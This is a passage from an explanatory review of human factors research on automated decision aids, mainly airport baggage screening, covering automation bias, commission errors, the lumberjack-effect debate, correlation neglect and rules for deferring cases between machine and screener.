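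A false alarm can also cause a miss directly, by drawing attention to the wrong part of an image. Huegli and colleagues tested this with 112 professional airport screeners and analyzed data from 99 of them. The screeners searched X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives, and a simulated explosives detector drew red frames on the images. The detector found 75% of the bombs and had a false-alarm rate of 7% in every condition. In one condition, all its false alarms appeared on harmless bags. In another, they all appeared on bags with a gun or knife somewhere else in the image, and in a third, they appeared on both kinds of bag.

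Screeners missed more knives when the frames appeared in the wrong place. An aid for one kind of target can therefore make people worse at finding another. The formulas for an ideal pair leave out this effect, because they treat the screener's own judgment as equally good with or without the machine. Huegli and colleagues suggest giving screeners clear instructions about such alarms, or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second inspection.

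### How operators' habits change with experience

In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students complete 100 short trials. The students had to keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while also looking for people in four photographs, and could see only one of the two displays at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and was right in 70% of its "danger" announcements and 84% of its "safe" ones. Nobody told the students these rates.

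Between the first and last quarters of the session, the share of alarms that students acted on without looking at the photographs rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences they accepted without looking rose from 44% to 65%. Their detection scores stayed about the same, while their joystick scores improved. They had used the aid to free up attention for the joystick task, a sensible use that detection scores alone would not show.

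The students' average drifted towards the aid's actual reliability, as if they were matching it, but few individuals did so. By the last quarter, 20 of the 41 accepted more than 90% of the aid's silences without checking. When the aid raised an alarm, about as many students almost always acted without checking as almost never did. An average can therefore resemble one strategy even when people use opposite ones, so participants in the dot task may also have deferred at very different rates.

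### Counting the same evidence twice

In the dot task, the computer generated the aid's errors at random, without reference to the image, so they were independent of the participants' errors. People fell short because they gave the aid too little weight. When a person and a machine examine the same evidence, the person may also count that evidence twice. If the machine flags a dark shape that the screener has already noticed, for example, the screener may treat the flag as independent confirmation, although both judgments come from the same shape.

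Economists call treating correlated judgments as independent **correlation neglect**. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it makes a machine's help harmful. In their model, a person and a machine estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each judgment is but treats the two as independent.

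The model measures accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τₕ that of the person's evidence and τₐ that of the machine's, and let *T* be the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are:

- 1 / (τ₀ + τₕ) for the person alone
- 1 / (τ₀ + τₐ) for the machine alone
- 1 / *T* + 2λτₐ / *T*² for the person with the machine

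The term 2λτₐ / *T*² is the cost of the overlap. It includes both the information the machine fails to add and the person's double counting. The machine alone beats the aided person once its precision exceeds

τₐ = [τₕ − 2λτ₀ + √((τₕ − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτₕ(τ₀ + τₕ))] / 4λ.

For example, let τ₀ and τₕ both equal 1, so that τₐ expresses the machine's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with machine is best | Machine alone is best |
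|---:|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | Below 2.19 | Above 2.19 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When less than half of the machine's information overlaps with the person's, even a weak machine helps. With more overlap, a weak machine makes the person worse at the task, because it adds little new information and the person counts the shared information twice. With these values, the aided person is never the best choice when the overlap exceeds 75%.

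A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would do at least as well with the machine's help as either could alone. The threshold therefore exists only because people combine the judgments badly. Amin and colleagues conclude that a steadily improving machine will eventually overtake any aided person who does not learn to use it better. They argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as a machine improves, provided the machine uses the same kinds of clues. A new sensor could change the overlap. For instance, a machine that tested a bag for chemical traces would have much less in common with the screener than one that analysed the X-ray image.

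They therefore suggest that developers could train machines to predict what people tend to miss, and that training or better displays could help people tell new information from old.

The model describes only one mistake, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real job. Its thresholds also do not transfer directly to the checkpoint, because the model concerns estimates of a quantity. However, the d′ calculation above gives a similar result for classification. When the weights ignore the correlation, the pair performs worse than the machine alone once the correlation exceeds about 0.70.

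### Results across many experiments

The largest body of evidence comes from the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the meta-analysis uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

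People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In tasks that required a choice from a fixed set of options, as classification does, this shortfall was 0.27. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than the best of the two alone by 0.19, but this gain was not statistically significant.

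The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
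| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This skill mattered in nearly all of the systems, because in more than 95% of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The invented checkpoint resembles the hotel reviews because the machine is better than the screener.

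The results behind these averages differ greatly between experiments, and the tasks researchers choose to study may not represent real workplaces. Where the law or safety rules require a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between the combination and the person alone, rather than the better of the two parties, and this comparison favours using the AI.

A newer analysis reaches the same conclusion for generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds studies, extracts the results and updates the analysis as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination performed worse than the better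 of the two alone, by 0.35.

More capable AI has therefore not removed the shortfall. In the 2026 analysis, explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. These are exploratory comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways. The agents may also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The 2026 analysis excludes simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so it provides little evidence about the detectors that most checkpoints use.

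### When people override the machine well

Human and machine judgments can be combined well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as "bear", "knife" and "truck". Each person classified 192 images with an AI's help and 64 without. The AI shaded the possible categories green, using darker shades where it was more confident. For a third of the participants the AI was less accurate than people, for a third it was about as accurate, and for a third it was more accurate.

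All three groups did better with the AI than without it. The group with the weakest AI did better than the AI itself, so they had not simply copied its answers. Even when people had little confidence in their own judgment, they chose more accurately than if they had always accepted the AI's first choice.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared these results with a benchmark that counted an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have classified it correctly alone. To match it, someone would have to know who was right in every disagreement. Participants came close, and they could in principle have exceeded it, because a person who saw the AI's second choice might recognise an object that neither would have named alone.

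The researchers offer three reasons for the good results. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure. The participants had to rate their confidence in every answer, which may have made them think harder. They also saw the correct answer after each image, so they could learn when the AI tended to be wrong.

Feedback cannot be the full explanation, since participants in the dot task received it too. The task itself may matter more. Someone who cannot make out a distorted photograph may see the bear once the AI suggests "bear", and can reject "truck" if nothing in the image fits. A person looking at thousands of dots has no comparable way to check the answer "orange". Agreement between a person and an AI is also strong evidence that they are right when there are 16 categories, because they are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer by chance, whereas with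 two categories they always agree when both are wrong.

Baggage screening falls somewhere between these tasks. A frame around a knife can help the screener recognise it, but the word "danger" alone gives the screener little to check. Screeners also rarely learn whether a cleared bag was safe, and unlike in real screening, misjudging a photograph in the experiment had no serious consequences. Airports that already project stored images of weapons onto images of real bags could also run the machine on those combined images, then show screeners which weapons it missed.

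## Experiments that compare types and degrees of aid

Most experiments on combined judgment compare one aid with no aid. But an airport buying screening software has to choose between a frame around a shape, an estimate, a label, and a conveyor that acts on the label. Experiments that compare two or more of these aids can show which helps most when the machine is right and which does the most harm when it is wrong, and these may be the same aid.

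### Status or recommendation

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to fire at them. Some had no aid. Others had an aid that gave the aircraft's status ("friend" or "foe"), a recommended action ("fire" or "hold fire"), or both. *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) summarises the results. People with an aid were faster and more accurate than those without, and they answered more quickly when given a recommendation than when given a status. However, a wrong recommendation hurt performance more than a wrong status.

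A participant who reads "foe" still has to decide what to do, which may prompt another look at the aircraft, whereas one who reads "fire" can only comply or refuse. This difference might be smaller at a checkpoint, because "prohibited item" and "stop the bag" call for the same response.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two later experiments with similar results. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had pilots deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. One aid reported where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. When the aids were accurate, both considerably increased the number of correct responses. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The decline in performance was greater with the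 aid that recommended a response.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a command-and-control task to compare one aid that supplied information with three that gave increasing support for the decision. All four aids improved performance when they were accurate. Wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without help, and accuracy fell most with the aid that named a single best decision.

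These results do not mean that a designer should always choose the weaker aid. Suppose a recommendation makes decisions *a* percentage points more accurate than a status report when the machine is right, and *b* points less accurate when it is wrong. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the recommendation gives better average accuracy when

(1 − *e*)*a* > *eb*, or *e* < *a* / (*a* + *b*).

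With a gain of 5 points and a loss of 20, the recommendation is better if the machine is wrong in fewer than one case in five. The machine at the invented checkpoint is wrong on one bag in ten, so the recommendation would be better there. An airport would still want to know the gain and the loss separately for bags with a prohibited item, since the average mostly reflects harmless bags.

### Showing where to look or what to do

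Liechty compared a location aid with a decision aid in a simulated baggage task. Thirty people chose to "stop" or "pass" bags based on X-ray images, half of which contained a knife. Each person judged 200 images without help, 200 with a yellow circle around the area most likely to hold a weapon, and 200 with a coloured frame around the image, red for "stop" and green for "pass". The images appeared for between a quarter of a second and three seconds.

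The circle appeared on every image, so that its presence did not indicate whether there was a knife. It surrounded the knife in 90% of the bags that had one. The coloured frame was also 90% reliable, with a d′ of 2.56, the same as the invented machine's. Participants knew how reliable each aid was and learned after every image whether they had been right.

Both aids improved sensitivity. Liechty measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. Compared with no aid, the factor was 778 for the circle and 8.5 for the coloured frame. Between the two aids it was 0.30, so the data were about three times more likely if the aids were equally good than if they differed. Liechty reports a greater improvement with the circle in the abstract, but this direct comparison does not support that.

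Varying the viewing time made it possible to ask whether an aid speeds up the search or raises the level that people eventually reach. Liechty fitted a curve to each person's results:

d′ = *A*(1 − e^(−(*t* − *I*)/*R*)) for viewing times *t* longer than *I*.

Until time *I*, the person is only guessing. Sensitivity then rises towards a ceiling *A*, and a larger *R* means a slower rise. At time *I* + *R*, which Liechty calls the processing time, sensitivity has reached about 63% of the ceiling.

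Processing times were about the same in all three conditions. The average ceiling on sensitivity was 2.39 without help, 2.62 with the coloured frame and 2.98 with the circle. Only the difference between the circle and no aid had substantial support. With the coloured frame, people were barely more sensitive than the aid alone, although an ideal combination of independent judgements from the aid and an unaided person would reach about 3.5.

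The circle has one advantage over the coloured frame, which is that following it need not cause false alarms. Someone who looked only inside the circle and recognised every knife there would find 90% of the knives without any false alarms. Always obeying the coloured frame would also find 90%, but it would mean stopping 10% of the harmless bags. A misplaced circle can lead a person to miss a knife, but on a harmless bag it marks only a harmless area. The circle's benefit therefore depends on how well the person recognises the object inside it.

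An earlier luggage experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues (2006) found a clearer advantage for showing the target's location. Liechty points out that the decision aid in that experiment was a text message that appeared only after the image disappeared, so participants could not check it against the bag. In some earlier studies, the location cue appeared only when there was a target, so it was also a recommendation. The advantage may have come more from the timing and meaning of the cues than from the step they supported.

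Another 30 people did the same task with aids that were 60% reliable, and the benefit of both aids disappeared. If such a decision aid is wrong equally often on dangerous and harmless bags, its d′ is about 0.5, so it could not have helped them much. Liechty concludes that the results do not fit the theory that a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails.

These experiments are closer to checkpoint work than the aircraft studies but much simpler than the real job. Only one kind of target was used, and it was present in half the bags. The longest viewing time was half of what screeners often take. The individual curves were also uncertain because there were only about 40 images at each viewing time, and the fitting procedure failed for five of the 30 people in the first experiment.

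### Suggested labels for documents

Reviewers at some US institutions decide whether documents contain classified information by comparing them with an official guide. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) tested how software that suggests a label affects these decisions. In their first experiment, 14 participants each judged 24 paragraphs, 16 of them classified. Half of the paragraphs came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none.

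The suggestions imitated two kinds of software. One was a machine-learning model that scored the document and listed the terms behind its score. The other applied rules from the classification guide and cited the ones the document triggered. When the rule-based software wrongly suggested "unclassified", it gave no explanation because it had no rules to cite. The machine-learning model still listed terms and highlighted them in the text when it made the same mistake.

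Correct suggestions improved the reviewers' ability to tell classified from unclassified paragraphs, and wrong ones reduced it. Accuracy on classified paragraphs was 25% lower than with no suggestion when the machine-learning model wrongly labelled them "unclassified". Accuracy did not drop significantly when the rule-based software made the same mistake without an explanation. Stites and colleagues infer that people are more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when the software shows them more information.

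The inference is plausible but tentative, because the two kinds of wrong suggestion differed in the type of software as well as in the explanation. Each reviewer also saw only about two classified paragraphs with a wrong machine-learning suggestion, for roughly 28 judgments in all. If the finding holds, adding an analysis to a label can make the label harder to reject, even though the analysis gives the operator more to check.

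When the software wrongly labelled an unclassified paragraph "classified", the error mostly slowed reviewers down. Those who rejected the suggestion took longer than they did with no suggestion, probably because they read the text closely to make sure it contained nothing sensitive.

The second experiment used the output of an existing rule-based model on complete documents of up to 113 pages. The seven participants could click on a cited rule to see the text that triggered it. For classified documents, correct suggestions doubled accuracy compared with no suggestion (95% confidence interval, 43% to 157% increase). They also cut the time for correct answers by 42%. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy, but the interval ran from an 85% decrease to a 113% increase, so they may still have reduced it substantially.

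Reviewers were more confident when they agreed with a wrong "unclassified" suggestion from the software than when they correctly rejected one. A supervisor who double-checked only the decisions that reviewers felt unsure about would therefore tend to miss the wrong suggestions they had accepted.

### Three aids for diagnosing faults

Manzey and colleagues tested three degrees of automation in one experiment, then removed the aid to see what people could still do alone. The 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, a student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair and keep the system stable by hand for the minute the repair took. Diagnosing the fault is a classification task with nine categories.

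Fourteen students worked without help throughout. The other 42 had one of three aids:

- The first displayed a diagnosis.
- The second displayed a diagnosis and a list of the actions needed.
- The third displayed both and carried out the actions if the student approved.

The aids were available only in the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. At the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. The researchers had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

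| Measure while the aid was available | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time with oxygen out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

All three aids raised the share of correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for students without an aid. Adding a list of actions to the diagnosis made almost no difference, but having the aid carry out the actions saved time, kept the system more stable and reduced workload the most.

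People make a **commission error** when they accept a machine's wrong answer. Between a third and a half of each aided group made this error, while only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors at higher degrees of automation, but the three aided groups did not differ significantly.

The students may have made the same mistake about equally often with all three aids because each aid proposed a label. The aids differed only in what they did with that label, so the students had the same help with classification. To test whether a label misleads people more than an analysis does, the experiment would have needed an aid that didn't propose a label, but instead displayed, for example, the relevant readings or the probability of each fault.

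### Checking without noticing

Complacency means checking a machine's work less than its error rate warrants. Researchers can measure it by identifying the information a person needs to verify an answer, then recording how much of it they look at. The students had to click on a gauge or graph to see it, so Manzey and colleagues could tell what each of them had checked. While the aid was working, the students opened about 94% of the readings they needed to check its answers.

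The students checked less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, which required two readings, and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. In these complex cases, students with the most automated aid checked less than the other two groups, usually looking at the readings but skipping the adjustments.

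Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that would have exposed it, so incomplete checking did not explain most of the commission errors. The students who noticed the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people see contradictory information but discount it, and others look at it without taking it in.

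This weakens the argument that a screener who sees the full X-ray image can catch the machine's mistakes. After reading "clear," the screener may look straight at a knife and not notice it. Of the ten prohibited items that the hypothetical machine misses, a screener working alone would find eight. If the machine's "clear" caused the screener to overlook half of those, they would find only four.

In earlier experiments with the same kind of simulation, people who had seen the aid fail during training relied on it less. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a failure changed behaviour more than a period of reliable work did. Letting checkpoint screeners see some of the machine's misses early on might help them avoid relying on it too much.

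In the last block, without the aids, the students diagnosed faults as accurately as in the first block and more quickly. The two groups that had carried out the repairs themselves also became better at keeping oxygen in range, while the group whose aid had made the repairs for them became slightly worse. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers pooled the first two groups, and they describe the evidence as weak. The result suggests that people don't improve at a step they stop performing, in this case controlling the system by hand.

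Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the opposite in an earlier experiment with essentially the same task. One aid recommended actions, and the other carried them out unless the person vetoed them in time. People with the second aid coped better after it failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The veto period also changed the time pressure, and people improved a lot with practice, so it is hard to attribute the result to the degree of automation.

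### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Wickens and colleagues call the expected trade-off the **lumberjack effect**, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but worsen performance when it fails, partly because the operator has lost track of the situation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

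The 18 experiments measured very different things, such as how fast people found a fault or how accurately they made decisions. The meta-analysis therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, both by degree of automation and by result, and calculated Kendall's τ ("tau"), a correlation between two rankings:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P* × *Q*)

It compares the conditions two at a time. *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher result, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower result. *P* is the number of pairs that differ in degree, and *Q* is the number that differ in result. The meta-analysis counted two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. The value ranges from −1 to +1.

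The fault-diagnosis experiment has four conditions, which form six pairs. Participants were faster with each of the three aids than with manual work, and faster with the most automated aid than with the other two, which tied. This gives *C* = 5, *D* = 0, *P* = 6 and *Q* = 5, so τ = 5/√30, or +.91.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Rose with degree | Little or no change | Fell with degree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
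| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The average effects are in the predicted directions, but the experiments agree much less about the drawbacks of automation than about its benefit in routine operation. For instance, situation awareness improved with automation in two of the experiments, one of which was Endsley and Kaber's coloured-box experiment.

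The significance tests also favoured the theory because they were one-tailed, meaning that they tested for an effect only in the predicted direction. The correlation with workload was just above the usual 5% limit (*p* = .056), and the correlations with performance after a breakdown (*p* = .031) and situation awareness (*p* = .049) were below it. Two-tailed tests would double these *p*-values and leave only the benefit to routine performance significant.

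A larger problem is that manual work counts as the lowest degree of aid. In an experiment with three aids, the correlation is +.71 if all three improve on manual work by the same amount, which is the value for Crocoll and Coury's experiment. A positive correlation may therefore show only that having an aid is better than working manually.

The same applies to the drawbacks. The meta-analysis counted commission errors as a sign of lost situation awareness and gave Manzey and colleagues' experiment a correlation of −.71 on that measure. The formula gives this value when three aids tie and all are worse than manual work, which is the pattern in the commission errors. The experiment is evidence that a proposed diagnosis can mislead people, but not that adding more automation to the diagnosis makes this worse.

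Ranking also treats a small but statistically significant difference the same as a huge one, and it treats a difference that a small experiment failed to detect as a tie. The averages therefore show how consistently results change with the degree of automation, but not how many more errors a designer should expect.

### Is there a critical boundary?

The meta-analysis looked separately at six experiments whose aids ranged from analysing information to selecting an action. The degree of aid correlated +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a breakdown. These results led to the proposal that the danger rises sharply when the machine starts to choose what to do. People who choose an action themselves may stay more aware of the situation and be readier to take over, much as people tend to remember words they have produced better than words they have only read.

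The −.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch conducted both. Their 2011 experiment has a correlation of −1. Their 2012 experiment with engineering students has a correlation of −.82, which is the value the formula gives when two of three aids tie and the most automated one does worse. In that experiment, performance dropped between the aid that recommended actions and the one that carried them out. Students who had received only a diagnosis did not do significantly better after the breakdown than those who had also received recommendations, so the 2012 result does not support a boundary between analysis and action selection.

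Across the other seven experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, the average correlation is about −.17. The evidence that higher degrees of aid make breakdowns harder to handle therefore depends heavily on one group's work.

The experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues provide better support for the boundary. In all three, wrong advice about what to do caused more harm than wrong information. None of these experiments contributed to the −.90, which concerns aids that stopped working rather than aids that gave wrong answers.

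In classification, a wrong answer is usually a more serious failure than a crash. If the screening software crashes, the screener notices immediately and can ask for more time or close the lane, but the screener gets no warning when the software labels a bag "clear" with a knife inside. Checkpoint managers therefore have more reason to worry about the effects of wrong labels than about screeners' ability to work without the software, unless the software is so reliable that screeners almost never have to judge a bag themselves.

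The meta-analysis also disputes the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation, because it found no degree below which the benefits come without costs. It recommends that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a breakdown would be serious.

### Students and professionals

Most of the 18 experiments tested students, often after only a few hours of training. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such results do not justify predictions about complex workplaces. They looked separately at the four experiments with other participants.

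| Participants | Setting | τ for routine performance |
|---|---|---:|
| Military personnel without relevant expertise | Commercial simulator, complex scenarios | −.82 |
| Military personnel with some relevant expertise | Laboratory simulator, futuristic scenarios | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity simulator | 0 |
| Airline pilots | Full-scope simulator, complex scenarios | +1 |

These four experiments average +.05 for routine performance, compared with +.66 for the other 12. They provide very little evidence about the drawbacks of automation. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. The three that measured situation awareness also found no effect.

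The table is weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than the averages suggest. Only the controllers and the pilots clearly did tasks from their own professions. The pilots took part in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, which is one of the best demonstrations that a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but it included so few experts that it could easily have missed such an effect.

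Jamieson and Skraaning also cite practitioners who tried to use levels of automation and gave up. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration describes several airlines that told pilots to work at defined levels but later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody had. These cases show that a single scale can be a poor guide to using or designing a system, but not whether people handle failures worse when a machine does more.

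Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts grew out of years of work with nuclear plant operators. Their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) listed a series of simulator studies that began in 1997. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they used data from licensed crews in a full-scale simulator to test the lumberjack effect. The crews carried out realistic procedures at four degrees of automation, starting with manual work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, a large effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

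### Whether the nuclear study was a fair test

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020. Three of the four had also written the meta-analysis, so both sides were defending their own work.

Their most important objection is that the study's failure scenarios involved a fault in the plant, not in the automation. The automation was a computerised system that helped crews run tests on the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenarios, a valve in the plant did not close, but the computerised system kept working. A system that helps operators deal with faults should be expected to help, or at least do no harm, when a fault occurs. The equivalent at a checkpoint would be putting a gun in a bag while the detector is working normally, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the detector misses the gun.

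Wickens and colleagues also dispute the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether the operators knew how important different plant readings were at a given moment. A person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They argue that the measure partly reflects general knowledge of the plant, and that awareness of the current readings is what would help a crew respond to a failure. This objection is harder to assess, because knowing which readings matter is part of understanding a situation, but the result does not show that the crews knew what those readings were.

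The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off. With only eight crews in each condition, it also could have missed a real effect on performance after a failure, and the published results did not state how large an effect it could reliably have found. A Bayesian analysis like Liechty's would have helped, because it can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. Sample size does not explain the rise in situation awareness, however, so that result depends on whether the measure is valid.

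The crews' opinions fit the theory better. When asked, they reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues consider them important because the questions addressed the theory directly. Designers can use ratings to detect that operators feel less involved, but operators may be wrong about whether this affects their work.

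Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings and regard the question as open. To settle it, a study would need to measure the routine performance of experienced operators, then make the aid itself fail or give wrong advice. It would also need enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

Such a study would be easier at airports than in nuclear plants. There are enough professional screeners that Huegli and colleagues could test 112 of them in their experiment on misplaced alarms. Many airports already insert images of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, so researchers could give some screeners a frame and others a label, have the software fail to flag some of the inserted weapons, and count how many of those each group found.

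## Dividing the cases between the human and the machine

In most of the experiments described so far, the operator judged every item and the aid gave the same kind of help each time. An airport could instead let the machine decide some bags alone and pass the rest to a screener, a practice known as **deferral**. The level of automation then differs from bag to bag. The machine may decide one suitcase at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale, while the screener sees the next as a plain X-ray image, at level 1.

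Deferral saves the operator's time. It can also improve accuracy, because people who review the answers of a more accurate machine often do worse than the machine alone.

### When to clear a bag without review

The machine should clear a bag alone if this has a lower expected cost than showing it to a screener. Let *p* be the probability that the bag holds a prohibited item, *M* the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *c* the cost of the screener's time. The screener has a hit rate of *h* and a false-alarm rate of *f*. Clearing the bag without review has an expected cost of *pM*. A review costs *c* plus the expected cost of the screener's own errors, so the machine should clear the bag when

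*pM* < *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fF*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* < (*c* + *fF*) / (*hM* + *fF*).

Suppose a review carries a penalty of 1, a miss 10,000 and a false alarm 5. The screener at the invented checkpoint finds 80% of prohibited items and wrongly stops 10% of harmless bags, so the limit is 1.5 / 8,000.5, or about 0.00019 (one bag in 5,300). With a perfect screener, the limit would be 1 / 10,000, or 0.0001. The limit is higher with a fallible screener because a review is worth less if the screener may overlook the item or stop a harmless bag.

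A yes-or-no answer from the invented machine is not enough to clear a bag, because about one unflagged bag in 900 holds a prohibited item, six times the limit. The machine would have to estimate the probability that each bag holds a prohibited item, so that the airport could pick out the safest ones. The table shows how 10,000 bags would divide if the machine's evidence follows the normal distributions used to calculate its d′ of 2.56. The table also includes a third option, sending a bag straight to a hand search that finds any prohibited item.

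| Estimated probability | Cheapest option | Harmless bags | Bags with a prohibited item |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.0002 | Machine clears | 3,882 | 0.2 |
| 0.0002 to 0.0017 | Screener reviews | 3,295 | 2.2 |
| Above 0.0017 | Hand search | 2,723 | 97.5 |

The machine would clear 39% of the bags. Compared with having a screener review those bags, this would let through about one more prohibited item per 55,000 bags screened. More than a quarter of all bags would go straight to a hand search, because a miss is assumed to be as bad as 2,000 wasted searches. An airport without enough search tables would have to have screeners review some of those bags first.

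### What the limit assumes

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, but calibration is hard to check when the probabilities are this small. To be 95% confident that no more than one in 5,300 of the bags with a given estimate holds a prohibited item, the airport would have to open about 16,000 such bags and find no prohibited items. Even then, the result would hold only while travellers behaved as before, and a smuggler who learned what kind of bag the machine clears could start using one.

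The rule also assumes the screener's error rates are the same for every bag. But items the machine rates as nearly harmless may also be hard for people to spot. If the screener finds only half of them, the limit rises to 0.0003. A less capable screener thus justifies more automatic clearing, although training the screener may be better.

### Learning to defer

The simplest way to divide cases is a confidence cut-off, where the machine labels the cases above the cut-off and defers the rest to a person. This doesn't account for whether the person is any better at the deferred cases. **Learning to defer** does, by training the machine on people's past answers as well as the correct ones. For each training case, the procedure counts the machine's error if the machine labels the case, or the person's error plus any penalty for using their time if it defers. Minimising the total trains the machine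 to defer where the person is stronger.

Suppose the invented checkpoint handles four equally common kinds of bag, all errors are equally bad, and using the screener's time carries no penalty. The confidence cut-off defers to the screener any kind of bag on which the machine's error rate exceeds 10%.

| Main contents | Machine's error rate | Screener's error rate | Confidence cut-off | Learned rule |
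|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Clothes | 2% | 5% | Machine | Machine |
| Food | 8% | 3% | Machine | Screener |
| Cables | 20% | 30% | Screener | Machine |
| Toys | 20% | 5% | Screener | Screener |

Both rules give the screener half of the bags, but the average error rate is 11.25% with the cut-off and 7.5% with the learned rule. The cut-off sends the screener the cables, which the screener judges even worse than the machine does, and leaves the food to the machine, although the screener judges it better.

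An early experiment used a rule much like a confidence cut-off. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, had 24 people identify simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. Four cues, each correct 60% of the time, were available to both the person and the computer. A fifth, correct 76% of the time, was available only to the person, who had to discover its value through practice. The participants worked under three arrangements:

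- In the manual condition, the person identified every aircraft.
- In the override condition, the computer identified every aircraft and the person could reverse its answers.
- In the screening condition, the computer identified an aircraft only if at least three of its four cues agreed, and marked the rest "unknown" for the person.

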